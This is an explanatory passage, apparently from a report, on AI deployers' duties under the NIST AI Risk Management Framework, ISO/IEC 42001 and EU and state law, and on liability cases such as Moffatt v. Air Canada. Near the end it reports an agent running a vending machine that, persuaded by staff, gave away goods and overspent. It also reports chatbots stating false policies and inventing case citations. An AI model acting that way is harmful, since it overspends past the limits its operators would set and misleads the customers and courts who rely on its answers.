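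The structure of the AI Act also matters, because it provides for codes of practice on general-purpose models, where providers have the duties, and on AI-generated content, where both providers and deployers have duties. The labelling code has a section for deployers because Article 50(4) already gave them specific duties. The high-risk rules give deployers far more duties, but the Act leaves the technical detail of those rules mainly to standards, which are for providers.

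Labelling also suits a code because outsiders can see the result. A customer can see whether the lender's video has an icon, but nobody outside the lender can tell whether its credit officers really have the authority to overrule a score, or whether it carried out the risk assessment it promised under Canada's code.

A missing icon alone proves nothing, though, since the presenter might be a real person. Section 1 can help if the provider of the video generator has signed it, because a journalist can then run the unlabelled video through the provider's free detection tool. A positive result would show that the provider's system had generated or altered the video, and the journalist could ask the lender why it had no label. The lender could still claim that an exception applied, but it would have to give its reason in public.

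The method fails if the lender used a generator that adds no marks, which is easy to do with some open models, or if someone has removed the marks. It works worst for text, because text watermarks are unreliable, public access to the detectors may be limited, and a publisher can claim that an editor reviewed the article. The code doesn't require a record of individual reviews, so an authority that doubted the claim would have little to check beyond a policy and a name.

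## How deployers use the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. The framework covers almost everything a deployer does with AI, but in much more general terms than the EU labelling code, which covers one small part of that work and specifies even the letters on the icon. It describes the results that good risk management should produce. Unlike Canada's code, it has no table assigning each measure to developers or managers, so each firm has to work out which results it can bring about.

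### Functions, categories and subcategories

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts the work into four functions, with 19 categories and 72 subcategories between them.

| Function | What the firm does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and trains staff | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
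| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks and responds to failures | 4 | 13 |

Most subcategories describe an outcome in a sentence or two. Under Govern 1.6, for example, a firm has a way to inventory its AI systems and funds it according to the firm's priorities. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests actions for reaching each outcome. The Playbook is also voluntary, and NIST says the framework's actions are not a checklist.

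NIST expects most firms to start with Govern, move on to Map, then Measure and Manage, and repeat the cycle as the system changes. After Map, a firm should know enough to decide whether to go ahead with the system. Under Manage 2.1, it also considers alternatives that don't use AI. A repayment calculator would give many of the hypothetical lender's customers the right answer every time, so the lender's assistant might only need to link to one.

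Measure is the largest function and probably the hardest for a deployer, because some of its subcategories concern how the model works or was trained. The lender can't explain how a hosted model works (Measure 2.9) or assess the environmental impact of training it (Measure 2.12). Under Measure 1.1, firms document the risks they will not or cannot measure. The lender could record that it has no access to the model's training data and list the tests it runs on the outputs instead.

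### Tasks for those who deploy and operate

NIST describes the tasks of AI actors in the framework's appendix, and several of these tasks fall to deployers.

| Tasks | What they include | Who might do them at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Acquiring models, products or services from another company | Finance and legal staff |
| Deployment | Piloting the system, checking that it works with older software and complies with the law, preparing staff for the change | IT and customer-service managers |
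| Operation and monitoring | Running the system and regularly assessing its output and effects | Customer-service and compliance staff |
| Testing during operation | Tracking errors and incidents, recalibrating, handling redress | Someone who did not configure the assistant |
| Governance and oversight | Taking responsibility for the organisation as a whole | Senior managers and the board |

NIST classifies a lender's suppliers as "third-party entities" and warns that their risk tolerance may differ from the lender's. A vendor might accept a scoring tool that wrongly rejects 5% of reliable borrowers, while the lender wants no more than 2%.

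The appendix gives procurement only one sentence, which identifies who does it but not what they should check. In its comments on the second draft, the Center for Inclusive Change raised a similar problem. It thought the life cycle suited a buyer who commissions a customised system and works on it with the developer, but might miss several of the buyer's steps when a firm buys a finished product such as a background-check system. Most deployers buy finished products. The *AI Roles Interdependencies Framework* (2024), from ACT, a trade association of app developers, matches tasks to named roles, such as foundation model developer, to make them easier to assign.

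### The subcategories for bought technology

Govern 6 covers third-party software and data. Under Govern 6.1, a firm has policies for the risks they bring, including infringement of someone else's intellectual property. Govern 6.2 adds contingency plans for failures in third-party data or AI systems that the firm considers high-risk, whether or not the EU AI Act classifies them that way. The lender would need one plan in case its model's host goes offline and another in case the host retires the model version its assistant uses.

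Map 1.1 covers the system's intended purpose, the laws that apply and the people who will use it. A supplier can do little of this work, since the model's developer doesn't know that some of the lender's customers are behind on their payments and writing in their second language. Map 2.2 covers the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will oversee its output. Map 4 applies the same analysis to every component, so the lender would list the assistant's model, documents and connected tools separately and identify its own control for each.

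Under Manage 3, the firm continues this after launch by regularly monitoring third-party resources, with Manage 3.2 specifically covering pre-trained models. For the lender, that means checking whether the model's host has changed the version.

### Building a profile

A firm adapts the framework by writing a profile, which NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web guide defines as an implementation of the functions, categories and subcategories for a particular setting, based on the firm's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. NIST provides no template, but it suggests describing both the current state and a target state, so that the firm can turn the differences into a list of work to do.

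The lender would write one profile for its assistant and another for its scoring tool, since the risks are so different. Part of the assistant's profile might look like this:

| Subcategory | Current state | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 6.2, third-party failures | No plan for an outage | Staff take over by phone and email within an hour |
| Map 3.3, scope of use | Answers any question about loans | Explains existing loans and declines to estimate eligibility |
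| Measure 2.11, fairness and bias | No comparison between languages | Monthly comparison of errors in English, French and Portuguese |
| Manage 3.2, pre-trained models | Finds out about new versions after the switch | Supplier gives notice, and staff test the new version first |

The target for Map 3.3 would also help to keep the assistant out of the EU's high-risk class.

### One subcategory in practice

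A firm that meets Manage 2.4 can override, disconnect or shut down a system that performs in ways inconsistent with its intended use, and the people responsible for doing so know it is their job.

The lender first needs a trigger, such as five confirmed wrong answers about repayment terms in one day. The assistant has about 1,300 conversations a day, so at an error rate of one in a thousand, chance alone would set off this trigger only about four times a year. The lender also needs staff to take over the conversations. If an employee can handle 50 a day, replacing the whole assistant would take 26 people, which a mid-sized lender probably can't spare. But if 15% of the conversations concern repayment terms, four people could handle those. The lender therefore builds one switch for that topic and another for the whole assistant. For the topic switch, a filter that intercepts questions before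 they reach the model is safer than an added instruction, which the model may not follow.

The deployer writes a short procedure that gives the trigger for using the switches and the names of two people who can use them. It also keeps a dated log of each test and each real use, with the time it took and anything that went wrong.

If the lender did all this only on paper, the log would be empty. One of the two named employees may have left, or may never have had the login. The clearest sign is a conflict between records, such as a complaints file showing eight wrong answers on a day when nobody used the shutdown switch. An internal auditor should start with the complaints file, because the complaints staff have no reason to make the shutdown procedure look good.

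### What the Generative AI Profile adds

NIST also writes profiles. Its Generative AI Profile, published on 26 July 2024, names 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests actions under many of the framework's subcategories. Most of the suggestions concern governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, because NIST drew on a public working group that concentrated on those subjects.

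Some of the 12 risks are mainly for model developers to manage. The lender can do little about whether a model can give instructions for making chemical weapons. It can do far more about confabulation, the profile's term for confidently stated false output, and about "human-AI configuration", which includes customers or staff trusting the system too much.

The risk most specific to deployers is "value chain and component integration", which covers problems in components from other companies that the deployer may be unable to trace or examine. The suggested actions include setting quality and security requirements in contracts, preparing a fallback (which may be manual work), and reassessing a model after fine-tuning it or connecting it to the firm's documents. For example, a lender that connects a model to its loan documents can't rely only on the developer's published test results, because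 those describe the model before the documents were connected.

NIST's Generative AI Profile lists the relevant AI actor tasks for the subcategories it covers, which is as close as NIST comes to dividing the work by role. The profile is less useful for AI agents, since NIST wrote it when most generative products only produced content for a person to read.

### Revisions and new profiles

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. According to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a trade blog post from March, the revision removes some of this language and keeps the four functions. But NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still describes the revision as under way.

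The parts of the framework most likely to change are Govern 3 on workforce diversity, Map 1.2 on demographic diversity and Measure 2.12 on environmental impact. Changes to Measure 2.11 on fairness and bias are harder to predict. Lenders should keep Measure 2.11 in their profiles regardless, because laws against discrimination in lending don't depend on NIST's wording.

NIST has begun several related projects. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out a plan for a profile for operators of critical infrastructure. These operators are mostly deployers, so the profile could be more useful to deployers than the general framework. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) reported on two drafts from the summer of 2026, one a method for organisations to build their own AI evaluations (*NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026) and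 the other a set of templates for public documentation (*NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation*, 2026). If suppliers adopted the templates, buyers could compare products without sending each vendor a questionnaire.

NIST has not yet published a profile for agents. An independent tracker, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, lists NIST's work on agentic AI as planned but unscheduled. The nearest substitute is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. Its ten voluntary practices cover agents that take significant actions without instruction and in breach of the operator's controls. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to deployers. The practices build on NIST's cybersecurity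 guidance, so a firm would use them alongside its profile.

Agents also make it less clear who should act when something fails. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May event with more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. ("SI" is short for super intelligence.)

### ISO/IEC 42001, which firms can certify against

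The NIST framework has no signatories and offers no certification. A firm that wants outside confirmation can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. It applies to organisations that use or develop AI.

The standard requires a firm to set a policy, assess its risks and the effects of its systems on people, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, including some on suppliers. The firm can leave controls out but must justify each omission in a statement of applicability. An independent certification body then audits the firm. Certificates normally last three years, with a check each year in between.

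The certificate covers how a firm manages AI, not the accuracy of any particular product. The firm also chooses the scope, so the vendor of the lender's scoring tool might hold a certificate that covers only its chatbot division. The lender should therefore ask for the scope and the statement of applicability as well as the certificate.

Certification costs money and NIST's framework is free, so a small deployer could reasonably use the framework for its own work and look for certification in its larger suppliers. Some firms face outside checks whether or not they are certified. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, has given its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI. It covers vendor risk, testing, monitoring and documentation (OCC (2026)). A bank with a well-kept NIST profile would already have many of the records an examiner might want.

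### State laws that reward the framework

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which regulated developers and deployers of high-risk systems, would have given deployers the strongest legal reason to use the framework. According to LexBlog, the act used the framework to help define a reasonable risk management policy. A firm sued by the attorney general could also have had a defence if it discovered the violation, for example through its own testing, cured it, and otherwise complied with the latest versions of both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, IRMI explains. The law also accepted comparable frameworks.

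It is unclear what "comply" would have meant in the Colorado AI Act, since the NIST framework lets users choose their subcategories. No court will settle the question, because Colorado repealed the law before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, after heavy opposition from industry and a lawsuit by x.AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law drops the requirements on risk management and impact assessment. Its account of enforcement includes a 60-day period to fix violations but no defence for firms that follow the NIST framework.

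The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that x.AI's lawsuit could delay it. If the lender expanded to Colorado, it would have to notify applicants that it uses the scoring tool and, within 30 days of a refusal, explain the tool's part in the decision. Applicants could ask for a human review where commercially reasonable. Under Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the customer-service assistant would fall outside the law only if nobody intended or configured it for such decisions and a usage policy prohibited using its output in them. A NIST profile that recorded the assistant's scope under Map 3.3 would help show this, but the profile itself earns no credit under the law.

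Texas still gives defendants a direct legal benefit for following the framework. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, protects a defendant that discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk management framework. This defence has limited use because the law's prohibitions for private firms mostly concern intentional wrongdoing, such as deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A lender whose tool was biased by accident would seldom need it. A narrower Montana law requires deployers of AI that controls critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy that takes into account NIST's framework or a similar one.

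Texas law refers to the latest version of the NIST profile, so a federal agency can change the content of a state legal defence. If NIST removes a subject from the profile, a Texas firm can drop it too without weakening its defence.

### Flexibility and the easy parts

The framework's flexibility suits deployers because they differ widely. A 20-person company with a meeting summariser and a hospital with triage software can both use it, and neither has to do work meant for the other. NIST accepts that some organisations will select from the subcategories while others have the capacity to apply them all. Because the outcomes are general, firms can also apply the framework to chatbots, even though NIST wrote most of it before ChatGPT came out.

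One objection to the framework is that firms can choose the parts that change nothing. In Map, 15 of the 18 subcategories call for the firm to document something, and a competent consultant could write most of that in two weeks without altering the system. Other subcategories require more work, such as Measure 1.3, which brings in independent assessors or internal experts who didn't build the system, and Measure 3.3, which lets people report problems and appeal outcomes. A firm that skipped both could still advertise that it uses the NIST framework, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

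Lawsuits may limit how freely deployers leave out the difficult parts of the framework. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that another voluntary NIST document, the draft Cyber AI Profile, could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. If the same happened to the risk framework, a firm might have to explain its omissions in court.

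An easier remedy is to follow ISO's rule and write down a reason for every subcategory the firm omits. The framework has 72 subcategories, so this would take a few pages, which customers or insurers could ask to read. The lender could easily justify leaving out the environmental impact of training a model it only rents, but it would struggle to justify leaving appeals out of the scoring tool's profile, since an applicant may be the only person who knows that the tool used the wrong income.

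## What deployers need from developers, and who answers for harm

A lender that recorded why it had left out parts of the NIST framework would often write that only the developer has the information. The EU AI Act and Canada's code are both meant to pass some of that information down the supply chain. How much a deployer receives depends on its role, the developer's habits and the contract between them. If the deployer doesn't receive the information and a customer loses money, a court may have to decide who pays.

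### What a deployer cannot find out alone

The hypothetical lender can ask its assistant thousands of questions and still not learn whether the model's knowledge of loans came from official guidance or internet forums. The lender also can't see the failures that the developer has already heard about from thousands of customers, so it would have to rediscover each one through the complaints it receives.

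Evaluation results are easier to obtain because the lender can run its own tests, though only on the model on offer, with the developer's safeguards in place. Changes to the model may be the hardest to notice. A host can replace a version overnight, and the lender's only clue may be that the assistant starts answering the same question differently.

| Information | Canada's code, for signatories | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
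|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Describe the types of data publicly, if the system is public | Relevant details in the instructions for use, where appropriate | Type and origin of the data, for firms that build on the model; a public summary for everyone |
| Known failures | Guidance on appropriate use; published limitations, if the system is public | Known circumstances that create risks | Enough to give builders a good understanding of the model's limitations |
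| Evaluation results | No explicit duty to pass them on | Expected accuracy, and performance for particular groups where appropriate | Not in the minimum list |
| Changes to the model | No explicit duty to give notice | Changes that the provider planned at the first assessment | Documentation kept up to date |

Canada's code sets no format for the guidance that developers owe managers. A developer could count advance notice of a new version as part of its promise to share risk information, but it could also leave that notice out without breaching any of the code's measures.

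The EU's rules for high-risk systems are more specific but won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, while its rules for general-purpose models already apply. Article 53(1)(b), in the European Commission's text, requires providers of these models to give firms that build systems on them a good understanding of the models' capabilities and limitations. The minimum contents, listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII*, start with the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies and release date, but don't include evaluation results. A developer could therefore supply everything on the list without disclosing how often the model is wrong, although it would struggle to convey a "good understanding" without any figures.

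Developers that signed the EU's code for general-purpose models commit to keeping this documentation current and giving it to such firms, according to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. Under the code, developers normally have 14 days to answer requests for more information.

### The written agreement in Article 25(4)

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of AI models, tools, services or components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Deployers aren't party to these agreements. If the vendor of the lender's scoring tool had built it on another company's model, the lender would see the results of the vendor's agreement with that company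 only in the vendor's instructions.

The July 2026 amendments also help a firm that becomes a provider, such as an employer that starts ranking job applicants with a general office assistant. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 25, the original provider must now supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many providers could do that with a sentence in their terms, so the employer's original provider may already have opted out.

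Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, describes how easily these arrangements break down. A company that sells a system built on someone else's model, as Microsoft does with Copilot and OpenAI's GPT, may not have full information about the model. A firm that uses a model through a cloud company has a contract with the cloud company but may have none with the model's developer. The firm may then fine-tune the model on data from a specialist supplier and connect it to documents that change every day. Each addition brings in another party that might have information the provider needs.

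Schnurr also warns that suppliers who find these duties vague or excessive may stop serving high-risk customers, and that the loss would be greatest in fields such as medicine. Suppliers benefit if people believe this prediction, but it is plausible because they lose almost nothing by excluding high-risk uses. The Act lets the AI Office publish voluntary model contract terms, which could reduce the uncertainty and would be most useful to firms without a legal department.

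Lawmakers have meanwhile tightened the rule. During negotiations on the amendments, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The final text of Article 25(4) names AI models among the things supplied.

### What developers disclose in practice

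*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much large developers publish about their main foundation models, which are roughly what the EU calls general-purpose models. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 cover the resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use.

The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit reports. The researchers gathered public documents for six others, with help from an AI agent. Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then respond, and those exchanges raised scores by almost ten points on average. The final average score was about 41 out of 100.

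| Company | Total score | Acquiring training data | Risks | Release and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 58% | 40% | 88% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 60% | 88% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 60% | 75% |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 20% | 88% |
| Amazon | 39 | 17% | 40% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 60% | 63% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 20% | 63% |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% | 50% |
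| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 0% | 63% |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a lower average score than the 58 recorded in 2024, but the drop overstates the change in transparency. The 2025 index kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones and made several others stricter. Still, some companies have become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

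Disclosure to deployers is weakest on training data. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the size of their data or its mix of languages and subjects, so the lender couldn't tell whether their models were trained on much Canadian French. Twelve companies published capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results on release. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model can score well on questions from its training data without being good at the task.

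They did better on changes to models, since all 13 published a change log. But six, including Amazon and Meta, had no published policy on model versions and retirement. A log shows the lender what has changed, often after the change has been made, and doesn't give it time to prepare.

Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in their final training run, which a firm modifying a model needs to know to apply the EU's one-third test.

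Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from being open about data, and that publishing risks could expose a company to claims from customers. ISED adds that companies may fear revealing proprietary methods or creating security problems. These reasons are valid, but IBM scored 95 even though it can be sued in the same courts.

The index has limits for a buyer. It covers only public disclosure, and a customer with a contract may receive more. It assesses the models that companies chose as their main ones as of May 2025, and newer models have replaced many of them. It gives disclosure of an organisation chart as much weight as disclosure of a risk evaluation. Cohere, the best-known model developer among the signatories to Canada's code, declined to take part and has no score.

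The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with about 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues think business customers have a stronger interest in the information because they take on the model's risks. The gap should encourage buyers to ask for more, although four companies are a very small sample and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

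### Questions to ask before buying

In its guide for managers, ISED suggests judging every vendor by the same criteria, including its record on responsible AI. The hard part is telling a useful answer from a polite one. The lender might use a list like this:

| Question | A useful answer | A reason to worry |
|---|---|---|
| What data trained the model? | Types, languages and latest date | "Publicly available information" |
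| Where does it fail? | Specific faults, such as errors in compound interest | "It may sometimes be inaccurate" |
| What tests did you run? | Results for the version on sale, with the name of the tester | Results for last year's version |
| How will we learn of changes? | Dated notice, with the old version still available | A web page that customers should check |
| Who else supplies parts of this product? | Names of the model developer, the host and any data suppliers | The vendor won't name the model |
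| Do you train on our conversations? | A clear no, or a way to delete them | A general privacy policy |

Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of several companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, don't explain whether a deletion request also removes someone's data from the training data.

Some questions matter only to certain buyers. A firm that will never fine-tune a model doesn't need to know how much compute was used to train it. But a lender should probably not buy a scoring tool from a vendor that can't name the model's developer, because that vendor can't pass on the developer's warnings.

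### Contract terms worth seeking

The lender has most to gain from notice of model changes, because it needs time to test a new version before customers use it. If testing takes three weeks, a week's notice is nearly useless. The lender should ask for at least 60 days' notice and the right to stay on the old version for that period. There is precedent for this. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its public documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. The contract should cover updates released under the same model name as well as retirements.

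An incident clause would require the supplier to warn the lender about serious faults that other customers have found. Without one, the lender might report its own problems to the supplier and hear nothing about anyone else's. Suppliers may resist because a written warning can become evidence in a lawsuit. The lender can make the clause easier to accept by limiting it to faults that affect the lender's own use and promising to keep the warnings confidential.

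Few large model suppliers would let a mid-sized lender inspect their premises or training data. The lender could reasonably settle for summaries of outside audits, written answers to follow-up questions and permission to run test attacks on its own assistant. It should confirm that it has this permission even if it asks for nothing else, because a supplier's security system might flag the tests as abuse and close the account.

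The largest suppliers promise to cover business customers' legal costs and damages from copyright claims over a model's output, on conditions such as keeping the supplier's filters switched on. They seldom offer this kind of promise, called an indemnity, for wrong answers. Their standard terms tend to cap total liability at about what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The vendor of a specialised product such as the scoring tool may be more flexible, because the lender's business matters more to it.

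In *AI and accountability*, the law firm A&O Shearman asks whether a company's contracts deal with the "squeezed middle". The phrase fits a company caught between a supplier's fixed terms and its own customers' claims. The lender is in this position with its assistant because it can't promise customers perfect answers and can't recover much from the supplier when an answer is wrong.

### When the terms are fixed

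A small company that can't negotiate any of this can still compare what suppliers publish and prefer one with a policy on versions. If the supplier allows it, the company can pin its product to a dated version of the model and choose when to change. It can also buy through a reseller or software vendor that has better terms with the model's developer and will pass them on.

AI can do some of the reading. Wan and colleagues compared their AI agent's searches with their own and found that, on average per company, the agent found information they had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so someone who understands the subject has to check the results.

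The company should send its questions anyway and keep the replies. If a developer has signed the EU's code and the company builds its own system for the EU market, the developer has committed to answering. If a supplier with no such commitment doesn't reply, the email still shows that the company tried. The remaining option is to use the model for fewer tasks, for example by leaving interest calculations to an ordinary calculator.

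### Safety tasks in suppliers' usage policies

Suppliers also put duties on their customers. The version of OpenAI's usage policies that took effect in October 2025 bars customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including credit and employment, without human review. Google's December 2024 policy has a similar rule for decisions that materially harm people's rights. For consumer-facing uses in fields such as finance and law, Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review the output before it is final, and the customer to disclose that it used AI. Suppliers revise these policies often, so a deployer should save the version it agreed to and check for changes.

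These rules could restrict the lender more than Canada's code does. If its assistant starts to estimate how much a customer could borrow, the lender may be breaking its contract as well as moving towards the EU's high-risk class. The supplier could suspend the account, which would stop the assistant's 40,000 conversations a month.

The rules are sensible, because only the lender can have a person review a refused loan. But they don't always come with the information needed to do that review well. Every company in the transparency index published the uses it permits and prohibits, while only three published evidence on how well their safeguards work. A credit officer told to review the model's output would benefit from knowing which kinds of output are usually wrong.

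A ban on high-risk uses can also serve as the supplier's opt-out under Article 25(2), but under the European Commission's draft guidelines the ban would not count if the supplier's marketing contradicts it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case on a deployer's liability involved a bereavement fare. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after he travelled. Air Canada refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out applications after travel.

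British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the other side owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a false statement, and that they suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. It also found that customers needn't check one part of the airline's website against another, and it rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, it awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

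The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and the airline put forward little evidence. Nobody sued the chatbot's supplier, so the tribunal had no reason to divide the blame between the two companies. But the tribunal used ordinary legal principles that would apply equally to a lender. If a lender's assistant told a customer that skipping a payment was free, the lender would probably have to honour that or pay compensation.

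If 40 of the lender's customers received a wrong answer each month and each lost as much as Moffatt, their losses would total about $26,000 a month. If the lender paid the model's host $2,000 a month and the contract capped liability at 12 months' fees, the lender could recover at most $24,000 for the whole year, and it would first have to show that the host was at fault. Most customers who receive a wrong answer lose nothing or never complain, so the real cost would be lower, but the lender would still bear nearly all of it.

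The Toronto car seller's dispute with the dealership never went to court. A model law from the UN's trade law body, cited by Reed and colleagues, suggests how a court might approach such a dispute. The law makes whoever uses an automated contracting system responsible for the resulting deals, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. The chatbot offered about a third more than the dealership was willing to pay, which could simply be a good price, so the seller would have had a strong case. If the offer had been ten times as high, the seller should have realised that something was wrong.

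### Claims against developers and vendors

Claims against companies that make AI have had mixed results. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software rejected him from more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let him pursue the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had handed it the task of rejecting candidates. In May 2025, she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants across the United States. These were preliminary rulings, and neither found that the software discriminates. But the agency argument worries vendors because it lets an applicant sue one supplier instead of hundreds of employers.

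OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist hadn't believed it, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong. Air Canada's accurate web page did not protect the airline in the same way, probably because the customer, Moffatt, was asking the company about its own rules, which people may reasonably expect it to know.

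In the same month, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character Technologies to proceed over the death of a teenage user of its chatbot. The company had both built and run the service, so it had no separate developer or deployer to blame. The parties later agreed to settle, and no court decided the main questions.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Someone injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence, and a firm that substantially modifies the product can become liable as a manufacturer. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses such as Moffatt's. The lender's customers would therefore still rely on national contract and consumer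 law, and most would claim against the lender first.

People who use AI carelessly also answer for it themselves. ISED reports that in 132 decisions between January 2024 and March 2026, Canadian courts and tribunals recorded a party citing a case that didn't exist. In 96 of those decisions, the court or tribunal found or inferred that AI had invented the case. The person who filed the document had to explain the citation to the judge, whichever company made the software.

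### Who should carry the duties

Those who would put most duties on developers point out that developers have the expertise and can fix a fault once for everyone. For example, only Microsoft could repair the flaw in its Copilot assistant. Opponents reply that deployers know the setting where the harm occurs, and that a developer can't protect customers it knows nothing about. Wan and colleagues report that even IBM and Writer lack information from deployers about how people use their models.

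Three faults in the lender's assistant show the limits of each argument. In the first, the model makes mistakes with compound interest. The developer can correct this for thousands of customers, while the lender may never find it. In the second, the assistant quotes last year's late fees because nobody replaced an old document. The developer couldn't have known, and any employee at the lender could have fixed it in five minutes. In the third, a new version of the model misreads a fee table that the old version read correctly. The new version may be better in general and the table may be clear to a person, but the combination produces wrong answers.

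A rule that put all responsibility on developers would handle the first fault well and the second badly, and a rule that put it all on deployers would do the reverse. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that holding someone accountable makes sense only if they knew of the risk and could control it. Unless the lender had tested the interest calculations, it neither knew of the risk in them nor could control it.

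Under a shared approach, each firm is responsible for what it controls. Reed and colleagues would weigh each firm's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its ability to prevent harm. This approach easily handles the first two faults. It can fail on the third, because each side can say that its own part worked. Whether the supplier gave advance notice would settle most of that argument. If the supplier gave the lender time to test the new version and the lender didn't, the lender should bear the loss. If the supplier changed the model without notice, it should pay much of the cost.

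Customers shouldn't have to work out whether the deployer or the developer is at fault. A borrower given the wrong repayment date knows only the lender, so the lender should compensate them first and then recover what it can from its supplier. Shared duties work badly for deployers if the contract prevents that recovery, as the usual liability caps nearly do. The strongest case for binding rules on developers is therefore that small deployers need information and notice but can't negotiate for them.

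### The same argument for AI agents

Agents make it harder to decide what each firm controls. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. In the first trial, Claude lost money, sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person. Better models and oversight tools, including a second agent as "CEO", substantially improved the results at Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

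The developer was unusually close to this system, yet its tests didn't predict what would happen in another company's office. That supports the view that deployers have to take responsibility for the setting where they use a system. The newspaper couldn't have retrained the model to resist persuasive staff, but it could have set a spending limit or required approval for gifts. Either would have prevented most of the losses without requiring any knowledge of how the model works.

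In an example from ISED, a shopper tells an agent to reorder a household item every month, and the agent buys twelve packages instead of one package of twelve. The developer could reduce such misunderstandings, but probably not eliminate them. The business operating the agent could require the shopper's confirmation for any order much larger than the last one. The shopper chose not to confirm each purchase, but avoiding that work is the point of having an agent. The business could have prevented the mistake most easily, so it seems the right party to pay. ISED notes that some businesses instead hold users responsible when agents misbehave, which leaves the loss with the person least able to prevent it.

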